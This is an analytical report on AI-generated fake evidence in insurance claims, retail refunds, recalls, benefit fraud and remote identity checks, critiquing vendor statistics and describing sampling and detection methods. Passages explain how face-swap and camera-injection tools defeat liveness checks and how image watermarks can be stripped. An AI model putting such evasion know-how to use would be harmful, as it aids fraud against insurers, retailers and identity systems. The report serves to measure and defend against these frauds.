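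Among the professionals, 66% thought that fraud using digital media often or very often goes undetected. They may well be right, but they were estimating the frequency of undetected fraud, which by definition they hadn't seen. The consumers had even less evidence for their estimates. Asked how often people use AI tools to manipulate documents for insurance claims, 62% chose "often" or "very often", which the questionnaire defined as more than 20% of the time.

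The answers about people's own conduct are more informative. Among consumers, 36% saw at least some likelihood that they would slightly touch up a photograph or document to help a claim, even against the insurer's rules. The share was 55% among Gen Z and 12% among baby boomers. A small edit may not be a lie, and 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see. Far fewer approved of deception, with 15% accepting exaggeration of the damage in a photograph and 13% accepting the creation of a photograph of damage that never happened.

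These answers suggest that perhaps one American adult in seven or eight would feel little discomfort about sending a false picture. Such discomfort is one of the things that deter people from faking evidence. In a separate British survey by Admiral, 13% of people admitted to having inflated an insurance claim. Neither survey gives the share of claims that are false, because people may hide dishonesty from a pollster or boast about things they would never do, and most of them make a claim only occasionally.

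### Percentages with no measurement behind them

VentaVid couldn't find the original source for the often-repeated figure that 20 to 30% of insurance claims now contain AI-altered media. It traced the figure to blog posts by Guidewire and SimpleSolve, which both sell software to insurers and attribute it to Shift Technology, another supplier. The available wording is that these claims "may now include altered images, fabricated documents, or synthetic medical reports", with no sample, period or definition of "altered".

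If a quarter of all claims were fakes that would not otherwise have been made, as most readers take the figure to mean, the total number of claims would have risen by a third, and insurers would have noticed. This suggests that the figure could be true only if most of the altered files came from people with real losses, who had perhaps cropped or brightened a picture, or from cheats who would otherwise have used another method.

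Another popular figure comes from Allianz UK, which reported in 2024 that cases of people using photo-editing apps to alter real photographs, videos and documents rose 300% between 2021/22 and 2022/23. Later writers called these "deepfake" claims. Allianz gave no case numbers, so the rise could have been from five cases to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

VentaVid also looked for the source of a statistic that 25% of claims are manipulated, which some articles attribute to Attestiv, a detection company. Attestiv's published material does not contain that figure. It does cite an industry estimate that up to one in ten property or casualty claims may be fraudulent, but that estimate is not about pictures.

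That estimate is weak. It goes back to interviews in the late 1980s in which American claims adjusters guessed that fraud made up about 10% of losses. In 1995 the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an American industry group, used that percentage to calculate a national figure of $80 billion. It later acknowledged that the body behind the interviews had never explained how it arrived at that percentage. European trade associations then adopted similar numbers. VentaVid quotes, second-hand, a contrary estimate by the researcher Richard Derrig of about 25 suspected frauds for each provable one. At that ratio, a 10% suspicion rate would mean 0.4% provable fraud.

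### Counting duplicate photographs

The largest published measurement of real claim photographs is a count of duplicates. In 2023 Verisk searched 768,000 images from a database shared by many American insurers and found 1,967 duplicates, or 0.26%. The duplicates were linked to 1,475 claims on which insurers paid about $5.3 million, and one photograph appeared in 44 claims. Verisk published the result in a press release and didn't explain how it chose the images.

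This measures one kind of reused evidence. It doesn't count generated pictures, edited pictures, or photographs copied from a website if no other claimant in the database had used them. Claimants also aren't responsible for every duplicate. In another case Verisk reported, one appraiser used the same photograph in 170 claims over two years, at a cost of more than $1 million.

The 0.26% is also a share of images, and each claim usually contains several. If the average claim had five photographs, the 768,000 images would come from about 154,000 claims, and 1,475 of those claims would be nearly 1%. With ten photographs per claim, it would be nearly 2%. The press release doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per claim.

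Counts of duplicate images will probably become less useful, because someone who can generate a new picture of a cracked bumper doesn't need to reuse an old one. If the duplicate rate fell over the next few years, it might mean that cheats had given up or that they had switched to generating images.

### Refund claims in China

Many of the published refund cases come from China, including one of the few that police have confirmed. *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) describes a seafood seller, Gao, who sent a customer eight live crabs in November 2025. The customer sent pictures and videos and said that six had arrived dead, and Gao refunded 195 yuan, about $27. She then noticed that the crabs' legs stuck up stiffly. One video showed two male and four female crabs, and another showed three of each. Gao had packed four males and four females, so either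 video could have been real on its own, but not both.

Gao posted her suspicions online, received threats and a privacy complaint, and went to the police. The police found that the customer had made the video on a phone, detained the customer for eight days and recovered the money. Eight days' detention is a heavy penalty for a 195-yuan fraud, but a seller first has to persuade the police to act.

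Other sellers have had less help. China Daily (2025) describes a citrus shop whose owner filmed every parcel before sending it. Customers claimed refunds with pictures of rotten or infested fruit, one of which had a trace of a watermark in the corner. The platform rejected the shop's complaint for lack of evidence, and the orders came to less than the 1,000 yuan needed to open a fraud case. A toy seller who challenged a refund for a 50-yuan plush toy won his appeal only after his account of it on social media drew wide attention. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told the paper that this kind of fraud was still rare and mostly involved fresh food, but could spread to other goods.

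Sometimes a seller can expose a fake by asking for something harder to generate. NDTV reports that a buyer withdrew a claim for a cracked mug as soon as the seller requested a video. In Li's article, a customer complained of loose stitching after wearing a pair of shoes for several days. The shoes had cost slightly more than 10 yuan, and the seller asked the customer to cut them up and film it. The customer first sent what looked like a generated clip, and cut up the shoes only when the seller insisted. The complaint may still have been true, even if the first video was fake.

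Interviews give a better idea of how these frauds work than of how common they are. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who had worked for merchants and 13 who had worked for platforms, one of whom had done both. Interviewees described generated images of mould on durians and cracks on the edges of shoes. One merchant found that somebody had used the same altered picture to claim compensation from four shops at once. Buyers also damaged goods themselves, tearing holes in clothes and breaking mirrors. A photograph of a torn dress is then real, and returning the dress wouldn't expose the lie.

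Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud, so their interviews can't be used to estimate how often claims include generated evidence. Platforms may not know either. One platform worker said that refund claims of up to 20 yuan that don't require a return are basically approved directly, and that the platform treats any false ones as an internal loss. Nobody examines the pictures in those claims, so the platform has no count of the fakes.

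In response, leading Chinese platforms have begun to cut back on refunds that don't require a return. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* also reports that the authorities have launched AI-based tools to detect fake refund pictures. Sellers such as Gao had asked the platforms for such tools.

### Refund claims elsewhere

Most American retailers that give numbers for generated evidence report small ones. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) describes a customer who told the bedding company Boll & Branch that a set of sheets had arrived torn. The tear in the pictures didn't look like torn cotton, and one picture carried an AI watermark. The company asked to see the damage on a video call and heard nothing more. Staff then checked recent complaints and found a handful of other pictures that looked generated. The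 chief executive, Scott Tannen, said the company had probably paid some such claims without realising.

Bogg Bag, which makes tote bags from a tough foam, sees such cases a couple of times a month. One shopper complained of twisted straps, received instructions for untwisting them, and then sent the same photograph again with a rip added. The company normally gets few complaints about defects, so a false one is easier to notice there than at a shop selling glassware.

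Companies that sell fraud prevention describe faster growth. Jordan Shamir, whose company Yofi works with thousands of brands, told Modern Retail that it had gone from seeing occasional cases to daily ones. The increase may be real, but a daily case across that many brands is still rare for each one. If Yofi saw five a day across 2,000 brands, each brand would have about one a year on average.

Forter, another fraud-prevention company, supplies the most widely reported figures. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* reports Forter's account of an $800,000 fraud ring that bought cheap items from home and fashion retailers, generated pictures of them broken, and collected instant refunds while keeping the goods. If each refund were $40, the ring would have needed 20,000 claims, which is more practical when the pictures are easy to generate.

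Forter also reported a 15% rise in returns abuse in six months, which it linked to AI-doctored pictures. Returns abuse also includes practices such as wearing a dress once and sending it back, and the company did not say how many claims had false pictures. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* adds that Forter considers generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse, though they may still be a small share of it. Forter's figure that more than 80% of fraud attacks on retailers use AI covers every type of attack and is reported without a definition of "using AI".

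The general estimates of return fraud don't measure generated evidence either, because they cover every kind of return fraud, in shops as well as online. Practical Ecommerce cites an estimate by the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns that 9% of the $849.9 billion of goods returned in the United States in 2025 were fraudulent, which would be about $76 billion. Modern Retail cites the same two organisations for about 14% and more than $100 billion. Armando Roggio of Practical Ecommerce said in July 2026 that he had seen no credible data on how much refund fraud in the United States involves AI.

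### Product recalls

When a company recalls a product, it offers refunds or replacements but may have no record of who bought it, so a claimant can fake the purchase as well as the damage, using a generated receipt, serial number and photograph.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for evidence on recall fraud in April 2026. *When Recalls Go Rogue*, by the law firm Foley, summarises the 20 comments submitted by the June deadline. Sedgwick, which manages recalls for manufacturers, gave an example of 20,000 suspected fraudulent claims that companies would have paid in the past. Several commenters wanted claimants to take photos live through an app, and others said that getting the product back was still the surest protection.

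The 20 comments can't show how many recall claims are false, and some came from companies that sell recall services and live-photo software. Sedgwick's example does show a problem that shop refunds don't have. Companies report to the regulator how many dangerous products they have dealt with, so a false claim for a nonexistent heater makes it look as if one more faulty heater is out of use. Requiring consumers to return the product would prevent that error, but individual commenters pointed out that this means more work for consumers, and some would keep using the faulty heater instead.

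### Rare, or rarely caught

It is reasonable to argue that the threat is overstated. Most of the alarming percentages come from companies that sell protection against it, and the retailers that describe their own experience mention a handful of cases or a couple a month. Fraud experts told Modern Retail that generated pictures were still less common than schemes such as altering a return label so that an empty box appears to have arrived. Many of the insurers' examples involve Photoshop or borrowed photographs. Generated evidence may also replace older fakes rather than add to them. If someone who would have edited a picture by hand uses an AI tool instead, the number of generated pictures rises but the insurer loses nothing extra.

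Generated evidence may be more common than the known cases suggest, because people caught those fakes by noticing a watermark, a third arm on a pair of glasses, an extra window, or crabs that changed sex between videos. Better image models make fewer of these mistakes, and a careful cheat checks for them before sending the file. Suppose a shop receives 100 fakes a month, and 20 contain a visible mistake that its staff notice. Two years later it receives 400, but only 2% contain one, so staff catch eight. The number of fakes in the shop's records has fallen by more than half, although it now receives four times as many.

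This argument shows that the number of caught fakes can't be used to estimate the total. It doesn't show that the total is large, since it would apply equally well if one claim in 1,000 were false or one in 30. Simon Klust, who leads the police unit for insurance fraud in Britain, said the ABI's detected cases were likely to be just the tip of the iceberg, but he gave no estimate of the rest.

Some facts limit how common generated evidence could be. Repairers see many of the cars that insurers price from photographs, and a retailer would notice, and could easily check in its own records, if damage claims for one product doubled while its packaging and courier stayed the same. But bad weather or a careless warehouse could easily cause a change of half a percentage point. The published evidence makes it hard to believe that 20 or 30% of claims contain generated evidence, but one or two per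 cent is entirely possible. Small refunds that don't require a return are the most likely to have a higher rate, because retailers pay them on the basis of a picture alone and nobody sees the goods afterwards.

### Measuring an institution's own rate

An institution can measure its own rate of generated evidence by picking claims at random and checking them by means that don't depend on the submitted file. An insurer can send somebody to inspect a damaged car. A retailer can pay the postage to have a broken vase returned, or compare the courier's recorded weight with a customer's report of a missing part. Staff can check an invoice by ringing the supplier on a number they found independently, since a forged invoice may carry the forger's number.

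The sample has to include claims that looked fine, especially those that software approved without an employee's review. Boll & Branch searched recent complaints for pictures that seemed generated, which is sensible but misses convincing fakes. Detection software has the same weakness, and it will also flag some genuine pictures.

The insurer should choose which claims to check as they arrive, before the owner repairs the car or the shopper throws the vase away. It shouldn't announce its choices in advance, because people who expect a visit may withdraw their claims. For small amounts, it can pay first and check afterwards so that honest customers don't have to wait for their money.

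The checker should record separately whether the loss was real and whether the file was genuine. A customer who replaces a lost receipt with a generated one has a real loss but a false file. A buyer who tears a dress and then claims a refund for the damage may support the false claim with a genuine photograph. An institution that records only "fraud" or "no fraud" can't tell whether it needs better checks on pictures or on people.

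Suppose five claims in a sample of 1,000 turn out to rest on faked evidence. The best estimate of the rate is 0.5%, but the number of fakes in a sample varies by chance, so the usual 95% range runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. If the true rate were 0.16%, only about one sample in 40 would contain five or more fakes, and if it were 1.2%, five or fewer would be about as unlikely.

Some claims may be fake even if a sample contains no fakes. If a share *p* of all claims is fake, the chance that 1,000 random claims are all genuine is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so a clean sample of 1,000 is good evidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate limit for other samples, so a clean sample of 100 shows only that the rate is probably below 3%.

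Even such rough estimates can be enough to decide how much to spend on detection. An insurer that pays 200,000 claims a year from photographs, at an average of £1,500, could check a sample of 1,000 with £50 visits for £50,000. Finding five fakes would put its losses between about £480,000 and £3.6 million a year. Finding none would put them below about £900,000, so a detection system costing £1 million a year couldn't pay for itself from the fakes already getting through, although it might still prevent an increase.

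If five claims in a sample of 1,000 prove false and another 20 claimants neither reply nor let anyone inspect the goods, the share of fakes in the sample is between 0.5% and 2.5%, before allowing for sampling error. Silence is suspicious, but honest people also ignore letters or decide that a £30 refund isn't worth the trouble. The institution should report both ends of the range and try harder to reach the claimants who didn't respond, because they may affect the estimate more than sampling error does.

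An insurer can get more from its inspection budget by checking suspicious claims at a higher rate, provided that it scales each group's results to the group's full size. Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 claims. Inspectors visit 200 of the flagged claims and find 20 fakes, which implies about 50 among all 500. They also visit 300 of the 9,500 unflagged claims and find one fake, which implies about 32 among all 9,500. The estimated total is 82 fakes, of which the software missed nearly two-fifths. But the estimate of missed fakes is based on a single discovery, and its 95% range is from one to about 175. To find out how many fakes the software misses, the insurer would have to spend most of its visits on unflagged claims.

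A second sample, drawn and checked in the same way a year later, will clearly show only a large change in the rate. If the number of fakes in 1,000 claims rose from five to ten, that could easily be chance. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, two samples with 15 fakes between them would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. Measuring a rate near 0.5% to within a fifth of its value takes about 19,000 inspections, which few institutions would pay for. Most will only be able to tell whether the rate is nearer one in 1,000 or one in 50.

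## Generated documents and faces in benefits and account opening

Some governments know more about their losses than insurers and retailers do, because they pay staff to check samples of benefit payments. These checks show that an agency can lose a lot of money without anyone forging a picture. In 2020, before image models were much use to forgers, the United States and Britain relaxed their evidence rules to pay people quickly, and fraud rose sharply in both countries.

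### Pandemic payments in the United States

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as the self-employed. Applicants self-certified that they had lost work because of the pandemic, and states paid them on that basis. A self-employed applicant has no employer to confirm past wages, so the self-certification was often the only evidence. Congress didn't require applicants to document their previous work until it passed another law that December.

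*Unemployment Insurance* (GAO, 2023) estimated that fraud across all unemployment programmes between April 2020 and May 2023 totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of the benefits paid. GAO sampled payments and, where it didn't know whether a case was fraudulent, filled in the answer from similar cases where it did. The total therefore depends on how well GAO's model of fraud risk fits the unsettled cases. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and also objected to the sampling, but didn't dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic.

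States reported $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds and classed only $5.3 billion as fraud, about 5% of GAO's lower estimate. Part of the gap may exist because states have trouble proving fraud against people they can't identify. States had recovered $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments, roughly 1% of GAO's estimate of total fraud.

GAO's range covers every method of fraud, so it doesn't show how much went to criminals using stolen identities and how much to real people who lied about their work. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance lost money mainly because it required so little evidence. In 2020 applicants didn't have to submit work documents. Forged images can't account for much of the fraud, since there were no work documents to forge and the emergency programmes ended in September 2021, about a year before image models came into wide use.

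### Universal Credit

Britain has a longer run of figures. Each year a specialist team at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, checks a sample of claims and works out the size of any error. One of these benefits is Universal Credit, for people who are out of work or on low incomes. In 2020, with jobcentres closed to most visitors and applications surging, DWP relaxed some of its usual interviews and document checks.

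Overpayments reached 14.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2021–22 and had fallen to 8.5% by 2025–26. Western (2026), a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), told Parliament that this was below the pre-pandemic level. But *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), by DWP's statisticians, describes the rate only as similar to those of 2018–19 and 2019–20, and says the fall from 9.5% the year before could have been due to chance.

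The overpayment rate for all benefits together has recovered less clearly. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts it at 2.4% of spending in 2019–20, or 3.1% including tax credits, an older payment that Universal Credit has been replacing. DWP considers the higher figure the fairer comparison. The rate was 3.6% in 2023–24 and 3.3% the following year. DWP's newest figure is 3.2%, which is close to the higher 2019–20 figure and a third above the lower one. Universal Credit makes up about a quarter of benefit spending and two-thirds of overpayments, so the overall rate rises as more people move onto it, even if claimants are as honest as before.

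DWP also records what each overpaid claimant got wrong. Fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, or £5.4 billion. Over £3.2 billion of that, more than 60%, went to people who hadn't declared earnings, a partner they lived with or savings. Undeclared earnings were the largest cause, and most of them came from self-employment. British employers report wages to the tax authority, but as with the American self-employed, no third party reports what a window cleaner is paid in cash, so DWP relies on the claimant's word.

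Most of these people didn't need to forge anything, because they only had to leave something out. Some may have sent an edited bank statement to hide money, and DWP's categories wouldn't separate them from people who just didn't declare their savings. But the Universal Credit fraud rate fell between 2022 and 2026, while image models went from crude to convincing. Generated evidence may have increased during those years without reversing the fall, and the department's reviewers may have accepted some good fakes. Even so, generated evidence seems unlikely to be a main cause of benefit fraud in Britain yet.

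### Ghost students

American colleges have a newer problem with "ghost students", fraudsters who enrol under stolen identities to collect federal grants and loans. The government sends the aid to the college, which keeps its fees and passes the rest to the student for living costs. Community colleges admit nearly everyone, and their low fees leave a large part of the aid for the student. Online courses let the fraudster enrol without being seen.

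The official counts differ because they measure different things. The FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million stolen, an official told ABC News in *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026). The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 ‘ghost student’ scammers after millions stolen* (2026) reports that investigators estimate the thefts at about $200 million. The Education Department's inspector general has uncovered more than $350 million in fraud over five years, according to The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid*, and an official there said this covers only the fraud his office knows about.

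The FBI's figures average about $160 an account, so most of the accounts probably collected nothing. One victim in Wisconsin learned that someone had applied for about $10,000 of loans in his name. If each successful account collected that much, 13,000 accounts, fewer than 2% of the total, would have collected the whole $130 million.

California's community colleges identified 31.4% of the applications they received in 2024 as fraudulent and lost about $13 million in state and federal money, as Blake (2026) reports in *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam*. That share is far higher than any insurer or shop has measured, because applying is free and a refused applicant loses nothing, so a ring can send thousands of applications and profit from the few that succeed. The colleges' screening may have flagged some real students and missed some fraudulent applications.

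The stolen identities mostly belong to real people, so a college that looks up the name will find that the person exists. AI helps the scammers handle the volume of work. Slashdot's *Thousands of 'Ghost Students' Use AI to Steal Millions In Student Loans* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegation that scammers used it to enrol fake students and complete their coursework. Teachers used to notice when a student never handed anything in, but now they receive essays. As with cover letters, coursework was evidence of a real person mainly because it took a person's time.

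But ghost students don't depend on AI. The Justice Department's *Detroiter Pleads Guilty in $16M Federal Student Aid Fraud Scheme* describes a man who admitted leading a decade-long scheme that used other people's identities. The scheme must have started long before language models could write an essay.

Investigators did not find the recent suspects by examining documents, either. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged five people after noticing unusual patterns in federal aid data, according to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026). A set of applications can look suspicious together even when each one looks fine. One of the five, who has pleaded not guilty, came to the authorities' attention when his roommate reported him.

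The government is now adding the checks it had left out. The Education Department says it had been verifying the identity of fewer than 1% of applicants, and that stricter controls stopped more than $1 billion of attempted fraud in 2025 (*U.S. Department of Education Prevents More Than $1 Billion*, 2025). That figure is the value of refused applications. It probably overstates the savings, because other controls might have stopped some of those applications and a refused fraud ring can apply again under another name. The department also has a reason to prefer a large figure, because it blames the previous administration for switching the checks off.

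Since April 2026, software has screened every federal aid application, and applicants it rates as high-risk have to show government identification and pass a live camera check, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026). By June, the Education Department's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement* credited the screening with stopping more than $100 million. A flagged applicant using a stolen name and Social Security number now also needs a picture of an identity document and a matching face, both of which can be generated.

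### AI-written records in Minnesota

The clearest court-documented cases of AI in benefit fraud involve written records. Minnesota's Housing Stabilization Services programme paid businesses to help elderly and disabled people find and keep housing. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, funded it. Businesses billed for each client they helped, and the insurance companies that handled the payments could ask for supporting records.

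Two men from Philadelphia committed Medicaid fraud in Minnesota by signing up about 230 people, many of them at homeless shelters, and billing for services they didn't provide. When insurers asked for documents, the men invented emails about their clients and used ChatGPT to write client notes. They pleaded guilty in February 2026 to taking about $3.5 million (IRS, *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*, 2026). Prosecutors called these the first charges in Minnesota over the use of AI in a health care fraud. In July, four more men admitted stealing about $2.2 million through a company that had signed up some 350 people. They had also used ChatGPT to write records when asked for proof (Justice Department, *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*).

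The two schemes began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and the programme paid without seeing any records. AI became useful to the fraudsters only once somebody asked questions. Writing believable notes on 230 people by hand, with different problems and dates for each, would take weeks, and repetition might give the writer away. A language model can do it in an afternoon. Requests for paperwork used to cause dishonest businesses real trouble, but they are now about as much work for honest businesses as for dishonest ones.

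The notes probably delayed discovery, but even perfect notes wouldn't have meant that clients had found homes. An insurer would have learned more by phoning ten clients and asking who was helping them with housing than by reading all the files.

### Fake identity documents for sale

Someone opening a bank account under a false name needs a picture of an identity document, and websites sell fake ones. The best documented is OnlyFake, whose Ukrainian operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026. The Justice Department's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes a site that produced images of driving licences for all 50 American states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. Customers could choose whether the image looked like a scan or a photograph of a document lying on a table.

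The site's customers generated at least 10,000 images between 2021 and 2024 and could buy up to 1,000 in one order. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, so the average price was at most about $120 an image, and less if customers generated more than 10,000. Prosecutors said customers used the images to get past identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. They didn't say how many accounts customers opened, and some of the images may have failed.

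It is less clear whether AI made them. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* calls the site AI-driven, while the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention AI. If the site only pasted a name and a face onto a template, its pictures were forgeries but not generated evidence as defined here, and a detector trained on the output of image models might miss them, though a bank would lose the same amount of money.

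After American prosecutors had Nazarenko extradited from Romania, the judge sentenced him in June 2026 to the year he had already spent in jail, although the offence carried up to 15 years. A bank can't count on penalties this light to deter the people who buy such images, most of whom the bank will never identify.

In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, warned banks about generated identity documents and other deepfakes, meaning pictures, video or sound that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person. FinCEN said banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving false documents that applicants had sent to pass identity checks. It asked banks to put a set phrase in future reports, which makes them easier to find and count.

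### How a remote identity check works

In a typical check, the applicant first photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence. Software reads the details and checks whether the layout, lettering and security features match a genuine document of that type. Unlike a clerk in a branch, the software has only a picture, which can look right even if no such document exists. Some systems also read the passport's chip or confirm the details with the issuing authority.

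The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video. Software converts the face in each picture into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. They never match exactly, because people age and lighting varies, so the bank sets a minimum similarity. A low minimum lets lookalikes through, while a high one turns away people with old passport photos.

A match between a selfie and a licence photo shows only that the two faces are similar, and the applicant supplied both pictures. A forger can put an invented face on a false licence and use the same face for the selfie, and the two will match closely.

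The third step, the liveness check, tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Some software checks the picture for signs of paper, a mask or a screen. Other software prompts the applicant to turn their head or blink, or flashes colours on the phone and checks for the reflection on the skin. If the prompts come in a random order, a video recorded beforehand won't match them. The system then combines the results with data about the phone and internet connection, and approves or refuses the applicant, or sends the case to an employee.

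In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera a mask, a printed photograph or a video playing on a screen. The camera's picture may show signs of this, such as glare from the screen or the flatness of the paper. In an injection attack, he feeds false images into the checking software without using a camera, so there is no screen or mask to detect. The software has to find flaws in the images themselves or use secured capture to detect that they didn't come from the phone's camera.

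What an attacker has to fake also depends on whose identity he claims. If he invents a person, he has to fake both the document and the face. If he steals an identity, he may have a genuine scan of the document, but he has to look like its owner. Face-swapping software puts the owner's face over his own while keeping his movements. A third kind of applicant opens an account with his own passport and face, then hands it to criminals for a fee. He passes every step because an identity check establishes who he is, not what he will do with the account.

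### What the deepfake tools could do

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026) surveys 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools that people were discussing or advertising on darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools could swap a face in real time, and only three of those could feed the result into a live check. Six preserved fine expressions well. Two handled poor lighting better than the rest, mainly in still or pre-recorded material. About 11 were for entertainment or social media. The most common weakness was that the swapped face lagged slightly when the person moved as instructed during the check.

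The injection tools cost from nothing to about $3,000. At $3,000, a criminal who opens 300 accounts pays $10 for each, which is not much of a barrier to an organised group. Reliability was a bigger problem than price. Three of the eight tools could carry live video, and most struggled to stay in sync with the prompts. They sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser, but generally failed against checks in apps that test whether the phone has been tampered with. The researchers thought most of the tools had limited ability to defeat modern systems reliably.

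This evidence is weak because the researchers judged the face-swapping tools from the makers' websites and documentation and didn't run them. Sellers may exaggerate, so some tools may do less than advertised. But the 25 tools were found on public forums and channels, so they may not include the best ones, which a criminal group would have reason to keep to itself. Documentation alone can't support the claim in the paper's summary that some tools already deliver convincing real-time impersonation.

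The collection is also old, since the researchers stopped collecting tools in April 2025 and video models have improved a great deal since. The World Economic Forum itself expected attackers to get much better within 12 to 15 months of publication, with injection attacks growing as more banks adopt prompts that a printed photograph cannot pass. A bank should treat the results as a list of weaknesses its supplier should test for, not as proof that its own check would hold today.

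### What suppliers count

Companies that sell identity checks publish most of the figures on attacks. The World Economic Forum cites iProov's report of a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024 and Jumio's of an 88% rise in 2025. Entrust, another supplier, reported a deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024, which works out to about 105,000 for the year.

These figures count attempts that each company caught among its own customers' applicants. Like Allianz's 300% rise, the two percentages come without case numbers. Like Admiral's total, the counts rise when detection improves. They also rise when the company signs more banks or when fraudsters retry, since one gang that fails 500 times in a weekend adds 500 attempts. Entrust's 105,000 attempts could be one in 100 checks or one in 10,000, depending on how many checks it ran.

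The steep percentages suggest that more people are trying, since several suppliers probably wouldn't see large rises if interest were flat. But these totals include only failed attempts. A bank wants to know how many succeeded, and a supplier can't learn that from its own refusals.

When a bank closes an account for fraud, it can review the pictures and device records from the day the account was opened to learn how the applicant got through. This works best for stolen identities, because the real owner eventually receives a bill or a debt collector's letter and complains. The Wisconsin man heard about the student loan in his name within weeks. Nobody complains on behalf of an invented person, so an account in that name can stay open for years if its user repays small debts on time. To find those accounts, a bank has to take a random sample of the ones it opened remotely, including those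 in good standing, and check with the issuing authorities whether the documents exist.

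## Checking a file after it arrives

Detection means judging from a submitted file whether someone generated, edited or reused it. A claims system can run several checks on one photograph, usually starting with the cheap automatic ones and ending with a review by an employee. The checks cover the file's record of when and where the phone took the picture, copies of it elsewhere, marks left by an image generator, traces in the pixels, and anything in the scene that makes no sense.

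### Metadata

A photograph's file usually records the date, the time and the model of phone, often the location, and sometimes the software that last changed it. Software can compare this information, called metadata, with the claim. Verisk's *The Democratization of Fraud* (2026), a brochure for its image-checking product, gives the example of a "fresh" photograph, supposedly of yesterday's storm damage, that was taken six months earlier in another state. Similar tools check PDF invoices and receipts for signs of tampering.

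Metadata checks catch careless people, but Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, a summary of the consultancy's research on fake car damage, concludes that they are easy to bypass. Ordinary handling also destroys metadata, since messaging apps commonly remove most of it and a screenshot is a new file with a new date. If a driver's husband photographs her car and sends her the picture on WhatsApp, the file she forwards to the insurer may have no location and the wrong date. Missing metadata is therefore very weak evidence of fraud. A date that contradicts the claim is a good reason to ask for the original file from the phone.

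### Matching against earlier claims and the web

Matching software checks for reused evidence by turning each picture into a list of numbers, as an identity check does with faces, and looking for lists that are close. Comparing files exactly doesn't work, because cropping a picture or saving it again changes the file.

In *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, Morra and Lamberti (2019) tested methods for finding near-duplicate images on 201,961 photographs from 22,327 real insurance claims, mostly for buildings, and on a million pictures from the web. The best methods were very good at recognising altered copies of web pictures, including cropped and recoloured ones. They were much worse at matching claim photographs that showed the same damage from different positions. In the hardest comparison, the best method rated a true pair as more alike than an unrelated but similar-looking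 pair only 46% of the time, compared with 97% for the web pictures.

Cars are also difficult to match across photos. Li, Shen and Dong (*An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence*, 2018) took several photos of the scratches and dents on each of 92 parked cars, then searched for each car among the other pictures. Their system ranked the right car first 56.5% of the time. Both studies are old and newer software should do better, but a cheat who takes a new picture of an old dent will still be harder to catch than one who resends the old picture.

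Larger collections produce more false matches. Morra and Lamberti calculate that comparing every pair in a collection of a million images, with an error rate of one in a billion, would produce 500 false matches. Verisk's shared database holds more than 660 million images, so at the same error rate, checking new photographs against it would produce about two false matches for every three photographs on average. A supplier can reduce false matches by counting only near-exact copies as matches, but the software will then miss more pictures of the same damage taken from another angle.

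The shared database lets an insurer see that a rival has already paid for the same broken roof, which it couldn't learn from its own files. Verisk says that five of the ten largest American insurers contribute, and its count of duplicates shows that the method finds real cases. Searching the web can also expose edited pictures. In the British case of a van photograph taken from social media, the claimant had added a cracked bumper. Investigators found the unaltered original online, according to The Institutes, an American insurance education body.

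Compression and cropping affect matching less than most other checks, and an employee can confirm a match by looking at the two pictures. But matching can't catch a fake that has no earlier copy, like the invented vase, unless the cheat uses the fake twice.

### Watermarks from image generators

Some image generators mark their output. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into the pixels of images from its Nano Banana models, and software designed to detect the pattern can find it. OpenAI uses SynthID in GPT Image 2.5 and also attaches a signed record of the file's origin in a standard format called C2PA. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review first published in April 2026 and updated to cover models available on 1 October, compares these measures across generators.

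The attached record can easily be lost when someone converts the file, takes a screenshot or uploads it to a platform that saves it again. A watermark in the pixels is more durable, but the review advises institutions to test whether it survives their own cropping, compression and messaging. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes how a determined cheat can remove the watermark by passing the picture through a second image model on their own computer, which repaints it slightly.

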